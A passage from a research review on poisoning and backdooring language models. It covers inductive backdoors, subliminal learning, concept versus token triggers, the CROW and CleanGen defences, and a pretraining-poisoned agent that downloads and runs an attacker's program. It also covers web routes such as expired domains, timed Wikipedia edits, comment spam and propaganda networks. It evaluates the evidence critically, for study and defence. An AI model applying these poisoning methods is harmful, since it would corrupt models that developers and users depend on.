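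The poison was also easy to spot, since a standard quality classifier rated all of it as low quality. The same poisoned passages appeared repeatedly in the training data, so removing duplicates might weaken the attack further. More importantly for semantic poisoning, the secret prompts were token triggers. *Winter Soldier* is evidence that a model can learn a trigger it never saw in pretraining, but not that an attacker could do the same with a company or a topic, where honest text would compete with the poison.

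### Backdoors that the model infers

A model can also infer a trigger using information from its earlier training. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) introduced the term "inductive backdoor" for this. The poisoned examples look like harmless facts, but the model infers both the trigger and the resulting behaviour from them.

Suppose a famous car critic is known for loathing the carmaker Norvik. He also collects barometers, grew up in Leeds and never eats fish. An attacker adds post-training examples in which the assistant mentions these tastes and memories as its own. None of the examples concerns cars, so neither the trigger (a question about Norvik) nor the payload (disparaging the company) appears in the poisoned data. But a model that read about the critic in pretraining might connect the details, adopt his character and disparage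 Norvik whenever a user asks about it.

The training examples for the future-event backdoors included headlines that met the condition, paired with the payload, but no training example in the car-critic case showed the model what to do when someone mentions Norvik.

Betley and colleagues did find that models draw broad conclusions of this kind. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), they found that models fine-tuned on bird names from past centuries sometimes take on the persona of someone from that time. This experiment covers only half of an inductive backdoor, because the model inferred a behaviour that the data did not spell out but did not have to infer a condition that triggers it.

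In principle, the attacker needs no gradients and no copy of the target model, only a way to add fine-tuning examples and a good guess about what the model knows. But the attacker loses control over the result. The attack works only some of the time, and the attacker could hardly predict which of the critic's opinions the model would adopt without first trying the data on a similar model. A critic who hates Norvik probably has views on other carmakers too, and each of those views could cause false activations.

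*Lilith* (2026) examines whether a backdoor taught with one trigger can also respond to triggers that the victim never saw in training. This case is easy to confuse with poisoning that never mentions the trigger, but here the poisoned examples do contain one, so a defender may find them, though triggers absent from the data matter too.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

In subliminal learning, the poisoned data may consist only of numbers. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, using one language model as a teacher and another as a student. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B. They told the teacher in its instructions that it loved a certain animal, such as wolves, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of these. The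 student started as the same model as the teacher, but without the instructions about the animal. They then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Before this training, 8.9% of the student model's answers contained the word "wolf". Afterwards, up to 50.4% did, although the training data contained only numbers and none of the teacher's instructions.

The teacher's preference for wolves changes a few of the digits it generates, and Schrodi and colleagues found that the student no longer acquires the preference if it doesn't train on those digits. When it does train on them, it sometimes learns to match them by acquiring the preference rather than by memorising them. Nief and colleagues regard the reason for this as an open question.

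The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common and cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves each of the model's original weight matrices W₀ fixed and learns a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

B and A are two thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. With r = 8, the student mentioned wolves in 20.8% of its answers. The share peaked at 50.4% with r = 32 and fell to 10.3% at r = 512, close to where it started. When the researchers trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared. The best rank differed between animals, no rank worked for dolphins, and Llama 3.1 showed no subliminal learning.

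The student's system prompt, the short text that usually precedes a chatbot's conversation and tells the model what it is, mattered just as much. In one test, the student was trained with a system prompt saying that it was ChatGPT. It later named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt said that it was Qwen. Nief and colleagues also found that, for students trained with the Qwen prompt, applying the correction only at the word "Qwen" preserved most of the effect, while applying it everywhere except that word preserved very little. The name in the system prompt therefore acts much like an unintended token trigger.

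This makes subliminal learning an unreliable attack. The attacker has to get data from a closely related model into the developer's fine-tuning set, and success then depends on the developer's choice of LoRA rank and system prompt. The trait may also change during transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that students often picked up the teacher's colour or a related one. An attempt to pass on a dislike of Norvik could similarly produce a dislike of Scandinavian cars, though the published tests on open models mostly cover favourite animals, colours, trees and bands rather than opinions about companies.

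The title of Nief and colleagues' paper calls the effect a LoRA artefact, which goes further than their evidence in one respect. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 family models through OpenAI's commercial service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains its models, so outsiders cannot tell whether LoRA also explains those results.

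## Concept triggers and token triggers tested side by side

The attacks described so far differ in model, training data and payload as well as in trigger, so we learn little about triggers by comparing Yan and colleagues' success rate for Joe Biden with Gu and colleagues' for a bright pixel. A fair test would change only the trigger. In the Norvik case, researchers would train one model on slanted answers to questions about the company. They would train a second on the same questions and answers with a nonsense string added to each question, plus normal answers to the questions without the string. The experiments below each tested more than one kind of trigger within a single design, but they all changed something else along with the trigger.

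### Slanted answers on three topics

Das and colleagues ran more than 1,000 evaluations, most of them on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They used Yan and colleagues' requests about abortion, OpenAI and Joe Biden, and tried to make the model's answers more negative or more positive.

Two of the five attacks had token triggers. The Composite Backdoor Attack (CBA) spreads several trigger words over different parts of the prompt and produces the payload only if all are present. EmbedX searches for an internal vector that sets off the payload, then alters the vectors of real words to match it. The trigger words were ordinary words such as "truck" and "honestly", and they appeared in requests that were already about the topic.

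In the other three attacks, the topic was the trigger. The first, Virtual Prompt Injection, trains a model on slanted answers after removing the instruction that produced them. The second was plain fine-tuning on slanted answers, and the third was preference training with the slanted answer marked as the better of two.

Das and colleagues poisoned 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the training examples. They assume the attacker is a dishonest developer who slants a model and then publishes it for others to use, and only someone who controls the training could poison such large shares of the data. EmbedX also requires changes to the model itself. The results are therefore better evidence of what such a developer could do than of what an outsider could do by poisoning scraped text.

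Another language model, GPT-5-nano, rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the ratings by 10. A score of 0.48 means the answers were moderately negative on average, not that the attack success rate was 48%. Before any attack, the target model scored 0.13 on each topic. The table gives mean scores across topics and poisoning rates for attacks meant to produce negative answers. In each cell, the first figure is for training on the slanted answer alone, and the second is for training on a normal answer followed by the slanted one. CROW and CleanGen are methods of removing backdoors, explained below.

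| Attack | Trigger | No defence | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Words | 0.21, 0.17 | 0.15, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.13 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.19, 0.19 | 0.13, 0.13 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Topic | 0.37, 0.48 | 0.39, 0.44 | 0.14, 0.13 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21, 0.21 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.14, 0.14 |
| Preference training | Topic | 0.29, 0.26 | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.13, 0.14 |

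Das and colleagues conclude that semantic triggers are generally more effective at inducing negative bias. Most of that advantage comes from Virtual Prompt Injection. Plain fine-tuning on a topic did no better than the token attacks, and its score of 0.21 depends on the runs in which all the training examples were poisoned. In those runs, training on the slanted answer alone scored 0.24 for abortion, 0.44 for Biden and 0.58 for OpenAI. At lower poisoning rates, the same method averaged about 0.14, hardly more than the unpoisoned model, while CBA averaged about 0.18. The larger 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 showed the same pattern, with plain fine-tuning scoring between 0.12 and 0.17 when up to half of the examples were poisoned and between 0.30 and 0.57 when all were.

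A model trained only on hostile answers may become hostile about everything. Das and colleagues do not report how their models answered questions on other subjects, or how the token-triggered models answered the same requests without the trigger words. A model that disparaged Biden whether or not the prompt contained "truck" would have scored the same as one with a working token trigger. The scores therefore measure how negative the models were when the trigger was present, but not how much the negativity depended on it.

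### Better training data may explain the strongest attack

GPT-4 wrote the slanted answers for Virtual Prompt Injection, while the other attacks used answers from Llama 2 itself. Das and colleagues suspect that this is why Virtual Prompt Injection did best. The training procedure may also have contributed, because they ran Virtual Prompt Injection with its original code and settings.

Virtual Prompt Injection and plain fine-tuning both use the topic as the trigger, yet their scores differ by 0.16 in one variant and 0.27 in the other. Plain fine-tuning and the token attacks use different triggers but answers from the same model, and their scores differ by at most 0.04. On this evidence, the source of the slanted answers, or how the attacker trains on them, matters more than the kind of trigger. Das and colleagues did not test this directly by training a token attack on GPT-4's answers.

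Preference training also scored higher than the token attacks, but it badly damaged some models. The highest score in the main experiments, 0.61, came from a model trained to disparage Biden with 5% of its examples poisoned. That model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 46% to 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the other attacked models stayed within five percentage points of the original model's accuracy.

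### Why positive bias failed

None of the attacks made the model much more favourable. Attacks that aimed at positive answers had mean scores of 0.11 to 0.15, where lower is more favourable, and preference training made the model slightly less favourable. The best single result was 0.10, only 0.03 below the model's starting score.

One explanation is that the model was already favourable, as Alpaca was towards Biden in Yan and colleagues' tests. Das and colleagues add that the positive training answers may be harder to learn. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. Under the original Llama 2, the positive answers about Biden had a perplexity of 7.24, compared with 5.39 for the negative ones. The positive answers also had higher perplexity for the other two topics.

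The rating scale probably hid some of the effect too. It measures negativity, and its lowest point covers anything positive or supportive, so an answer's score would hardly change if it went from mildly favourable to gushing. If Norvik's own marketing department poisoned a model to praise its cars, this test might detect almost nothing. It would better show whether a rival could make the model disparage the cars.

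### Removing the backdoors

CROW repairs the suspect model without needing a second model or knowledge of the trigger. It builds on the finding that a model's activations change fairly smoothly from layer to layer on clean inputs but jump irregularly on triggered ones. CROW fine-tunes the model to make these changes more consistent.

CBA lost most of its effect after CROW, but EmbedX kept most of its own. Virtual Prompt Injection kept nearly all of its effect on average, and in some cases the model became more negative. These results don't establish that concept triggers are harder to remove, because CROW removed most of the effect of a concept backdoor installed by plain fine-tuning. With all the examples poisoned, CROW reduced that backdoor's score for negativity about OpenAI from 0.58 to 0.10, while the score for Virtual Prompt Injection rose from 0.49 to 0.58. Both backdoors had the same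 topic as their trigger, so something else made Virtual Prompt Injection more durable.

After treatment with CROW, the attacked models also scored lower on MMLU than the original Llama 2, which scored 46%. Models that Das and colleagues had attacked with token triggers averaged 38% to 40%. For concept triggers, the averages were 33% to 40% with Virtual Prompt Injection, 32% with plain fine-tuning and 29% with preference training. Das and colleagues had predicted that removing concept backdoors would reduce performance more because these backdoors involve changes across more of the model. The scores fit this prediction, but the researchers did not compare the models' parameters. CROW can also overcorrect. One model that they had trained to speak well of abortion went from 0.15 to 0.36 after treatment, where higher scores are more negative, and ended up far more negative than it was before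 the attack.

CleanGen works while the model is generating text. It compares the probability the suspect model gives each next token with the probability from a second, trusted model. If the suspect model gives a token a far higher probability, CleanGen uses the trusted model's token instead. This brought every attack's average down to 0.13 or 0.14, with MMLU scores between 44% and 48%. The defender has to keep two models in memory, which roughly doubles the computing needed.

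The CleanGen test favored the defender because the trusted model was the same Llama 2 before the attack. A defender who has that clean original could simply use it, unless they need what the fine-tuning added. A defender with only an unrelated model for comparison would find ordinary differences in the views the two models express, which might be hard to distinguish from a planted slant about Norvik.

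### A file path and a rare string in pretraining data

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied an attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the Qwen3 design and about 100 billion tokens of web text, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. They then used only clean data to post-train each model into a command-line agent, which writes commands for a computer to run. The payload was a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change the program long after training.

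The experiment compared two triggers: a row of unusual punctuation marks that does not occur in normal text, and any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic. Such a path could already exist on the company's machines, so the attacker would not have to insert it.

They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some stated the rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a message describing a software change, and presented the payload as the normal thing to run when the trigger is present. Others demonstrated the rule with a made-up conversation in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload.

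The agent attempted each test prompt 32 times, and a prompt counted as a success if at least one attempt contained the payload. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model after all of its post-training, averaged over three training runs. Figures in brackets are success rates for a single attempt.

| Poisoned documents | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| State the rule | 92.7% (50.9%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |
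| Demonstrate the behaviour | 3.2% (0.1%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

The 32-attempt measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once and whose trigger will turn up many times. It makes weak backdoors look stronger, though by less than one might expect. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of producing the payload at each attempt, the share of prompts with at least one success would be

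$$1-(1-0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%$$

The actual share was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on a small number of prompts. The rare string also gave unstable results, ranging from 3.8% to 20.0% across the three training runs. With the file path, the runs ranged from 87.9% to 96.7%.

### Stated rules and survival through post-training

Stating the rule worked much better than demonstrating it, whichever trigger the researchers used. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a way of responding, which thousands of clean conversations in post-training then overwrite. A stated rule is more like a fact about the world, and the model can still act on it because post-training teaches command-line use but may never contradict the false claim. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the two sets of documents also differed in other ways. The prose came in 50 styles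 and the conversations in only 20, and the conversations used different chat formats from the finished agent's.

The advantage of stated rules matters for semantic poisoning because a false claim about a company or topic is easy to state in prose. In the Norvik case, an attacker could plant ordinary documents on the web making claims about Norvik's systems, which might work better than odd-looking chatbot transcripts.

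Clean post-training did little to remove the strongest backdoor. It had three stages: fine-tuning on examples, preference training on safety data, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program can check. The file path succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The rare string succeeded on 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Before post-training, the file path averaged only 30.2% because the model had not yet learned the chat format of the requests, so the first stage made the backdoor usable.

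The post-training data probably contained few examples that paired a path naming Anthropic with a harmless answer, so it did little to weaken the backdoor. Post-training could do more to weaken a backdoor tied to a topic that people often ask about, as ordinary examples about Biden did when Yan and colleagues added them.

Larger models were more vulnerable. When the documents stated the rule, the file path succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The rare string's success rate rose from 2.1% to 4.0% and then 10.5%. The test covered only three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether the trend continues in commercial models many times larger. The middle model's results with the file path also varied widely, from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs.

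### How close the file path comes to a concept trigger

All the paths in the main test were new to the model. Hu and colleagues also tested paths taken from the poisoned documents. After the first stage of post-training, the success rate was 92.2% for these paths and 92.0% for the new ones, so the model had learned a pattern that covers many paths rather than memorizing specific ones.

All those paths still contained the same name, so a one-line program could detect the trigger. In the earlier ranking of triggers from narrow to broad, this trigger belongs with names rather than topics. To show that the model had learned something about the company, the researchers would have needed to test paths that belong to Anthropic but don't name it, and paths that contain the word "anthropic" for unrelated reasons. They call the trigger an "ordinary string" and leave open whether triggers that need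 more than string matching could last as well. The file path does share one important feature with a concept trigger: the victim supplies it.

The comparison with the rare string is also less direct than the table suggests, because the two triggers appeared in different kinds of request. The file paths appeared in requests to set up machines. In one published example, the user asks the agent to set up a group of servers with a remote setup script. A command that downloads and runs a script is close to what this user wants, so the model only has to use the attacker's address. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as checking which configuration files had changed in the past two days, and the researchers had removed any task that involved downloading or installing something. To produce the payload in these tasks, the model had to abandon the user's request.

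Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from how well the payload suited the request. Putting the rare string into the setup requests would have tested this. The string's position made little difference, since inserting it at a random point in the task gave 12.5%, compared with 10.5% when it was in a block of text after the task.

The controls were stronger for the rare string as well. When the researchers gave poisoned models the same tasks without the string, the models produced the payload in at most 0.06% of attempts. The researchers did not run a matching test for the file path, using setup requests that named another company or none. Models trained without poison never produced the payload on any of the prompts, so the poison was the cause, but the poisoned models could have been reacting partly to setup requests in general.

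Runs with less poison don't show the same advantage for the file path. With the rare string and the largest model, the success rate fell from 20.0% when 0.1% of tokens were poisoned to 0.8% at 0.01%. It was 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. These are single training runs, so the rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise. The file path had a final success rate of 0.0% in all five runs with 250 or 2,500 documents, although the largest model was tested only with 250. So its high success rate comes from the runs at 0.1%, which would be about 500,000 documents if they had the same average length.

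### Topics compared with a change of format

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used two topic triggers and one format trigger. Two small models were fine-tuned on data that planted a backdoor but also improved the models' scores on a standard test, which gives developers a reason to adopt the data. When the models sorted tweets by sentiment, they labeled any text about AI "negative". When they answered open questions, they refused harmless requests about preventing self-harm or overdoses. In a multiple-choice exam, the trigger was a change in the labels of the answer options.

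With 2% to 10% of the examples poisoned, attack success rates ranged from 82.3% to 100%. But each task had only one kind of trigger, so any difference between topic and format triggers could equally be a difference between tasks.

In the same experiment, Wu and colleagues had a language model write new training examples based on the poisoned ones, then discarded those too similar to the original test questions. Triggers based on format and triggers based on topic both survived, with success rates of at least 90.3% on all three tasks, though format might seem more likely to be lost in rewriting. The filter was meant to catch leaked test questions rather than poison, so these results are little evidence of how the examples would fare in a search for backdoors.

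### The two kinds compared

In the table, "measured" means an experiment recorded the effect, even if it did not isolate the trigger as the cause. "Argued" means the entry rests on reasoning. The table leaves out the file path, which falls between a concept trigger and a token trigger.

| | Token trigger | Concept trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the trigger | Argued: the attacker, who has to type the string or hide it in text that the model will read | Argued: ordinary users, whenever they bring up the subject |
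| Competing clean data | Argued: almost none for a nonsense string, more for a common word | Measured: ordinary examples about Biden reduced negative answers from 44.5% to 13.0% in Yan and colleagues' test |
| False activations | Measured: at most 0.06% of attempts without the rare string, in the tests by Hu and colleagues | Measured: negative answers rose from 0.0% to 1.5% for Kamala Harris and from 6.2% to 11.5% for DeepMind in Yan and colleagues' tests |
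| Visibility to filters | Measured: filters removed 47 of the 50 examples in which Xue and colleagues openly used the name "James Bond" as a trigger | Argued: each example can look normal, but an unusual number on one subject may stand out |
| Ease of removal | Measured: in tests by Das and colleagues, CROW removed most of CBA's effect but left most of EmbedX's, and CleanGen removed nearly all of both | Measured: CROW removed plain fine-tuning's effect but left most of Virtual Prompt Injection's, and CleanGen removed nearly all of both |

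## How poisoned text gets into web-scraped training data

Most experiments so far have started with poisoned text already in the training data. An outsider first has to get it there, and most text published on the web is never used to train a model.

Suppose a rival of Norvik publishes a page claiming that the brakes on Norvik's cars fail. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, first has to find it. Many developers use Common Crawl, whose monthly releases each contain roughly 2 billion pages. Its crawler saves the code that a website's server sends but doesn't run scripts, so if a script loads the article, the archived page won't contain it. Another program then extracts the main text and drops menus and other clutter. Filters discard documents that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or of apparently low quality, and a separate program removes duplicates.

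Curation removes most pages. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,904 raw Common Crawl responses through their own copies of the curation pipelines for three public datasets. The FineWeb pipeline kept 8.7% of the responses, the C4 pipeline 15.3% and the DCLM-baseline pipeline 0.2%. Language explains much of the loss, since only 28.1% of the responses were in English.

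The rival controls only what they publish. They can improve the claim's chances of entering the training data by putting it on sites that dataset builders already scrape, or by publishing so many copies that some end up in the dataset.

### Expired domains in image datasets

Some image datasets list web addresses instead of storing the images. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million image addresses with captions, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download the images themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the image at an address may have changed since the dataset's makers looked at it. They call the resulting attack split-view poisoning. An attacker can buy a web domain after its owner stops paying for it, then serve different images at the old addresses.

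Carlini and colleagues checked which domains had expired and what they would cost. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000, for no more than $60 a year. The same sum would have given control of 0.01% of COYO-700M, a similar dataset. Older datasets were more exposed. Expired domains hosted 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a collection of celebrity photographs from 2010, compared with 0.71% of LAION-400M. New datasets can also contain links to expired domains. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

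The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains, so Carlini and colleagues also measured how often people still download the datasets. They bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and at least half of its requests to those domains were for images in the dataset. They found more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

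Carlini and colleagues then tested the effect on a model by swapping images in their own copy of LAION-400M. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, a model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. The trigger was one particular picture, which is much narrower than a concept. The attacker cannot change the captions but can choose domains by caption. In the Norvik case, the attacker could look for expired domains that once hosted pictures captioned with the company's name and replace those pictures with wrecked cars. Carlini and colleagues did not test whether this would change how a model represents the company.

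The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, only one domain had both a new owner and different images, and the owner was a speculator showing advertisements. The search of LAION-400M was less thorough because the researchers inspected only a few thousand of the more than 4 million domains that hosted at least one changed image.

Since then, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, have published digital fingerprints of the original images so that downloaders can reject any that have changed. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the paper first appeared, did not include fingerprints. Datasets that store the text itself, such as those built from Common Crawl, are not vulnerable to this attack after publication, though pages from a domain's new owner could still enter the next crawl.

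### Edits timed to Wikipedia snapshots

Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live site and offers them a complete copy, or snapshot, twice a month. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot program copies an article during those minutes, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for an attack that exploits this.

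The program that made Wikipedia snapshots copied articles in a predictable order, so the researchers could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They also examined 18 months of edits to see how quickly editors reverted bad ones. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. An attacker's edit enters the snapshot if the attacker makes it before the program copies the article and nobody reverts it in between. From the chances of meeting both conditions, the researchers estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed edits would end up in a snapshot of the English Wikipedia. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

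These figures come from past records because Carlini and colleagues considered it unethical to make malicious edits. Nobody could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia in practice, since the site limits editing speed and blocks abusive accounts. But an attacker who targeted only the article on Norvik would have about a one-in-fifteen chance of getting a single well-timed edit into the snapshot. The reversion times cover only edits that somebody reverted. A mildly slanted sentence with a plausible source might remain in the article for years, in which case the attacker wouldn't need to time it.

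Carlini and colleagues reported the problem to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and the foundation's researchers acknowledged it. They propose changes to the snapshot process but do not report that Wikipedia adopted any.

### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset for pretraining. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked for a route into the rest of the web and settled on public comment sections. Their estimate multiplies the probabilities of three events for a page in Common Crawl:

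$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{open to comments}) \times P(\text{extracted}) \times P(\text{kept by filters})$$

For the first probability, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in the saved pages with poisoned ones averaging about 38 words. The extraction program kept 71.9% of these. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the rule-based filters, 40.4% of those passed the language filters and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter, which leaves 5.5%. The result is

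$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 250 ÷ 0.00134, or roughly 186,000 pages. Only about 6,300 of those would have comments at all.

The true number of attempts could be much higher. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so they did not measure how many comments a spam filter or moderator would delete. They also counted every page with comments as open to the attacker. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429 (23%) let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only that share, the number of attempts would rise to about 820,000. The estimate also assumes that the crawler returns to the page after the comment appears, because the sampled pages came from a past crawl.

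Once a comment is on a page, its wording seems to affect filtering less than the rest of the page does. The filters work on whole documents, and pages with their original comments survived at a similar rate (7.2%). Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite poisoned comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

The target of 250 pages is also doubtful for semantic poisoning. Graf and colleagues took it from experiments by Souly and colleagues (2025), who used a token trigger and much longer poisoned documents. Slanted comments about Norvik would be mixed with everything else people write about the company, so 250 short ones might have no effect. Graf and colleagues found that comment-like text could make small models favour one company over another, but they set the amount of poison as a share of tokens rather than a number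 of pages.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects several kinds of poison, using GPT-4o-mini to rewrite between 257 and 310 poisoned pages of each kind. A claim that one company or product is better than another survived in 65.3% of pages. A token trigger attached to harmful answers survived in only 6.7%, although the harmful content itself survived in 70.0%. Rewriting therefore favours poison that depends on meaning, such as a false claim about Norvik, which can still be effective when reworded, over a backdoor that needs a nonsense string to survive exactly.

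Graf and colleagues found that the text of automatically placed online advertisements does not reach the dataset, although paying to appear on thousands of sites at once seems a more convenient route. In more than a million advertising slots from Common Crawl, they found no text advertisements, and 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders for a script to fill. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, which ran the scripts. Most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames, whose contents a crawler does not save as part of the page. A few slots contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser.

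### Tarpits and Poison Fountain

Some website owners already feed bad data to AI crawlers on purpose. A tarpit is a program that traps a crawler in an endless series of generated pages to waste its time. Poison Fountain is a service that supplies text and computer code with deliberate errors, which website owners can serve to crawlers from their own sites. Zhang and colleagues looked for the output of such tools in Common Crawl. They found eight public addresses that Reddit users said were serving generated content, and downloaded every archived page from each.

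Common Crawl's releases from January to June 2026 contained 564 distinct documents from three of the addresses. A tarpit called Nepenthes supplied 495, a blogger's homemade tarpit 55 and Poison Fountain 14. The total excludes 4,353 distinct documents that Common Crawl holds from two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, another tarpit, because no Reddit post in the study disclosed those sites.

The other five addresses yielded no generated text. One site blocked AI crawlers, another loaded its text with a script, and a third returned only "too many requests" messages. The homemade tarpit reused a small stock of pages under many addresses, so its 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents. Removing duplicates would therefore eliminate most of its contribution.

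Zhang and colleagues also searched FineWeb, which covers crawls up to June 2025. Only Nepenthes had pages in Common Crawl by then. Two crawls included 36 of these pages, and the researchers found one of them among more than 443 million FineWeb documents. Their copy of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages, so one page out of 36 is about the expected number. The page they found contains fluent nonsense about baseball and Las Vegas.

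This is direct evidence that deliberately bad text can pass from a stranger's website into a published training set. All three sites belonged to the tools' developers, so the counts don't show how much output comes from ordinary websites that use the tools. The finding also shows little about backdoors, because Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the text. The tools also degrade training data in general, with errors on many subjects, rather than tying a concept to a chosen output. To make a model disparage Norvik, an operator would have to repeat the same claim about the company across the pages it published.

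### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

Propaganda networks publish consistent messages on chosen subjects. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed one such network, Pravda, a group of pro-Kremlin websites in many languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently aimed more at training data than at human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

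In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counted the articles in Common Crawl from the network's English-language site. It found 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site helps crawlers by offering a directory of its pages.

DFRLab also tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had learned text from several influence operations. It gave the model the first sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued the article word for word. DFRLab used the version without post-training, which is more likely to reproduce its training data.

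| Source | Found in Common Crawl | Did the model continue the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English site | About 40,000 articles by November 2025 | Not testable, since most are newer than the model's training data |
| An article by the Russian state broadcaster RT on supposed American biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| A site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No |
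| Articles on Glassbridge, a network of pro-China sites | Pages without their text, which a script loads | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release linked to Glassbridge | Readable text | Yes, almost word for word |

The recited passages show that propaganda can get through a major developer's filters, but not that the model treats the claims as true, because a model can recite an article and still describe it as false when asked. The failures to recite are also hard to interpret, because models usually memorise only text that appears many times in their training data. DFRLab takes the Doppelgänger result as evidence that pages in Common Crawl do not necessarily end up in a model's training data. This is plausible, but Meta could have trained on the Doppelgänger pages without the model being able to recite them.

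DFRLab's evidence does not justify its prediction that the Pravda articles will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects of interest to Russian foreign policy. Even if all 40,000 articles had appeared in one monthly release of 2 billion items, they would have made up 0.002% of it. Their share of the text on an obscure subject could be far higher, and the effect would depend on that share and on what the filters remove. Developers can also exclude the whole network. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing its domains along with other Russian state propaganda, which, to the developers' knowledge, nobody had done before.

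### Learned in training or found by search

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. This is the best-known evidence that the network influences chatbots, and a Lawfare article cites it when discussing deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. But the chatbots may have found the claims through live search, so the figure doesn't show that the claims reached any training data.

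Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to dispute it. In April 2025, they tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 themselves. They put 13 prompts to four instances of each chatbot in Britain and four in Switzerland, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

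All 34 citations came in response to narrow prompts about details that mainstream news had not covered. Three of the 13 prompts concerned well-known claims, so if the citations had been spread evenly, about eight would have come from those prompts. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable material, rather than to successful grooming. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) suggests that hostile states may be targeting data voids. The two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist can look for subjects that nobody else has covered and publish material on them.

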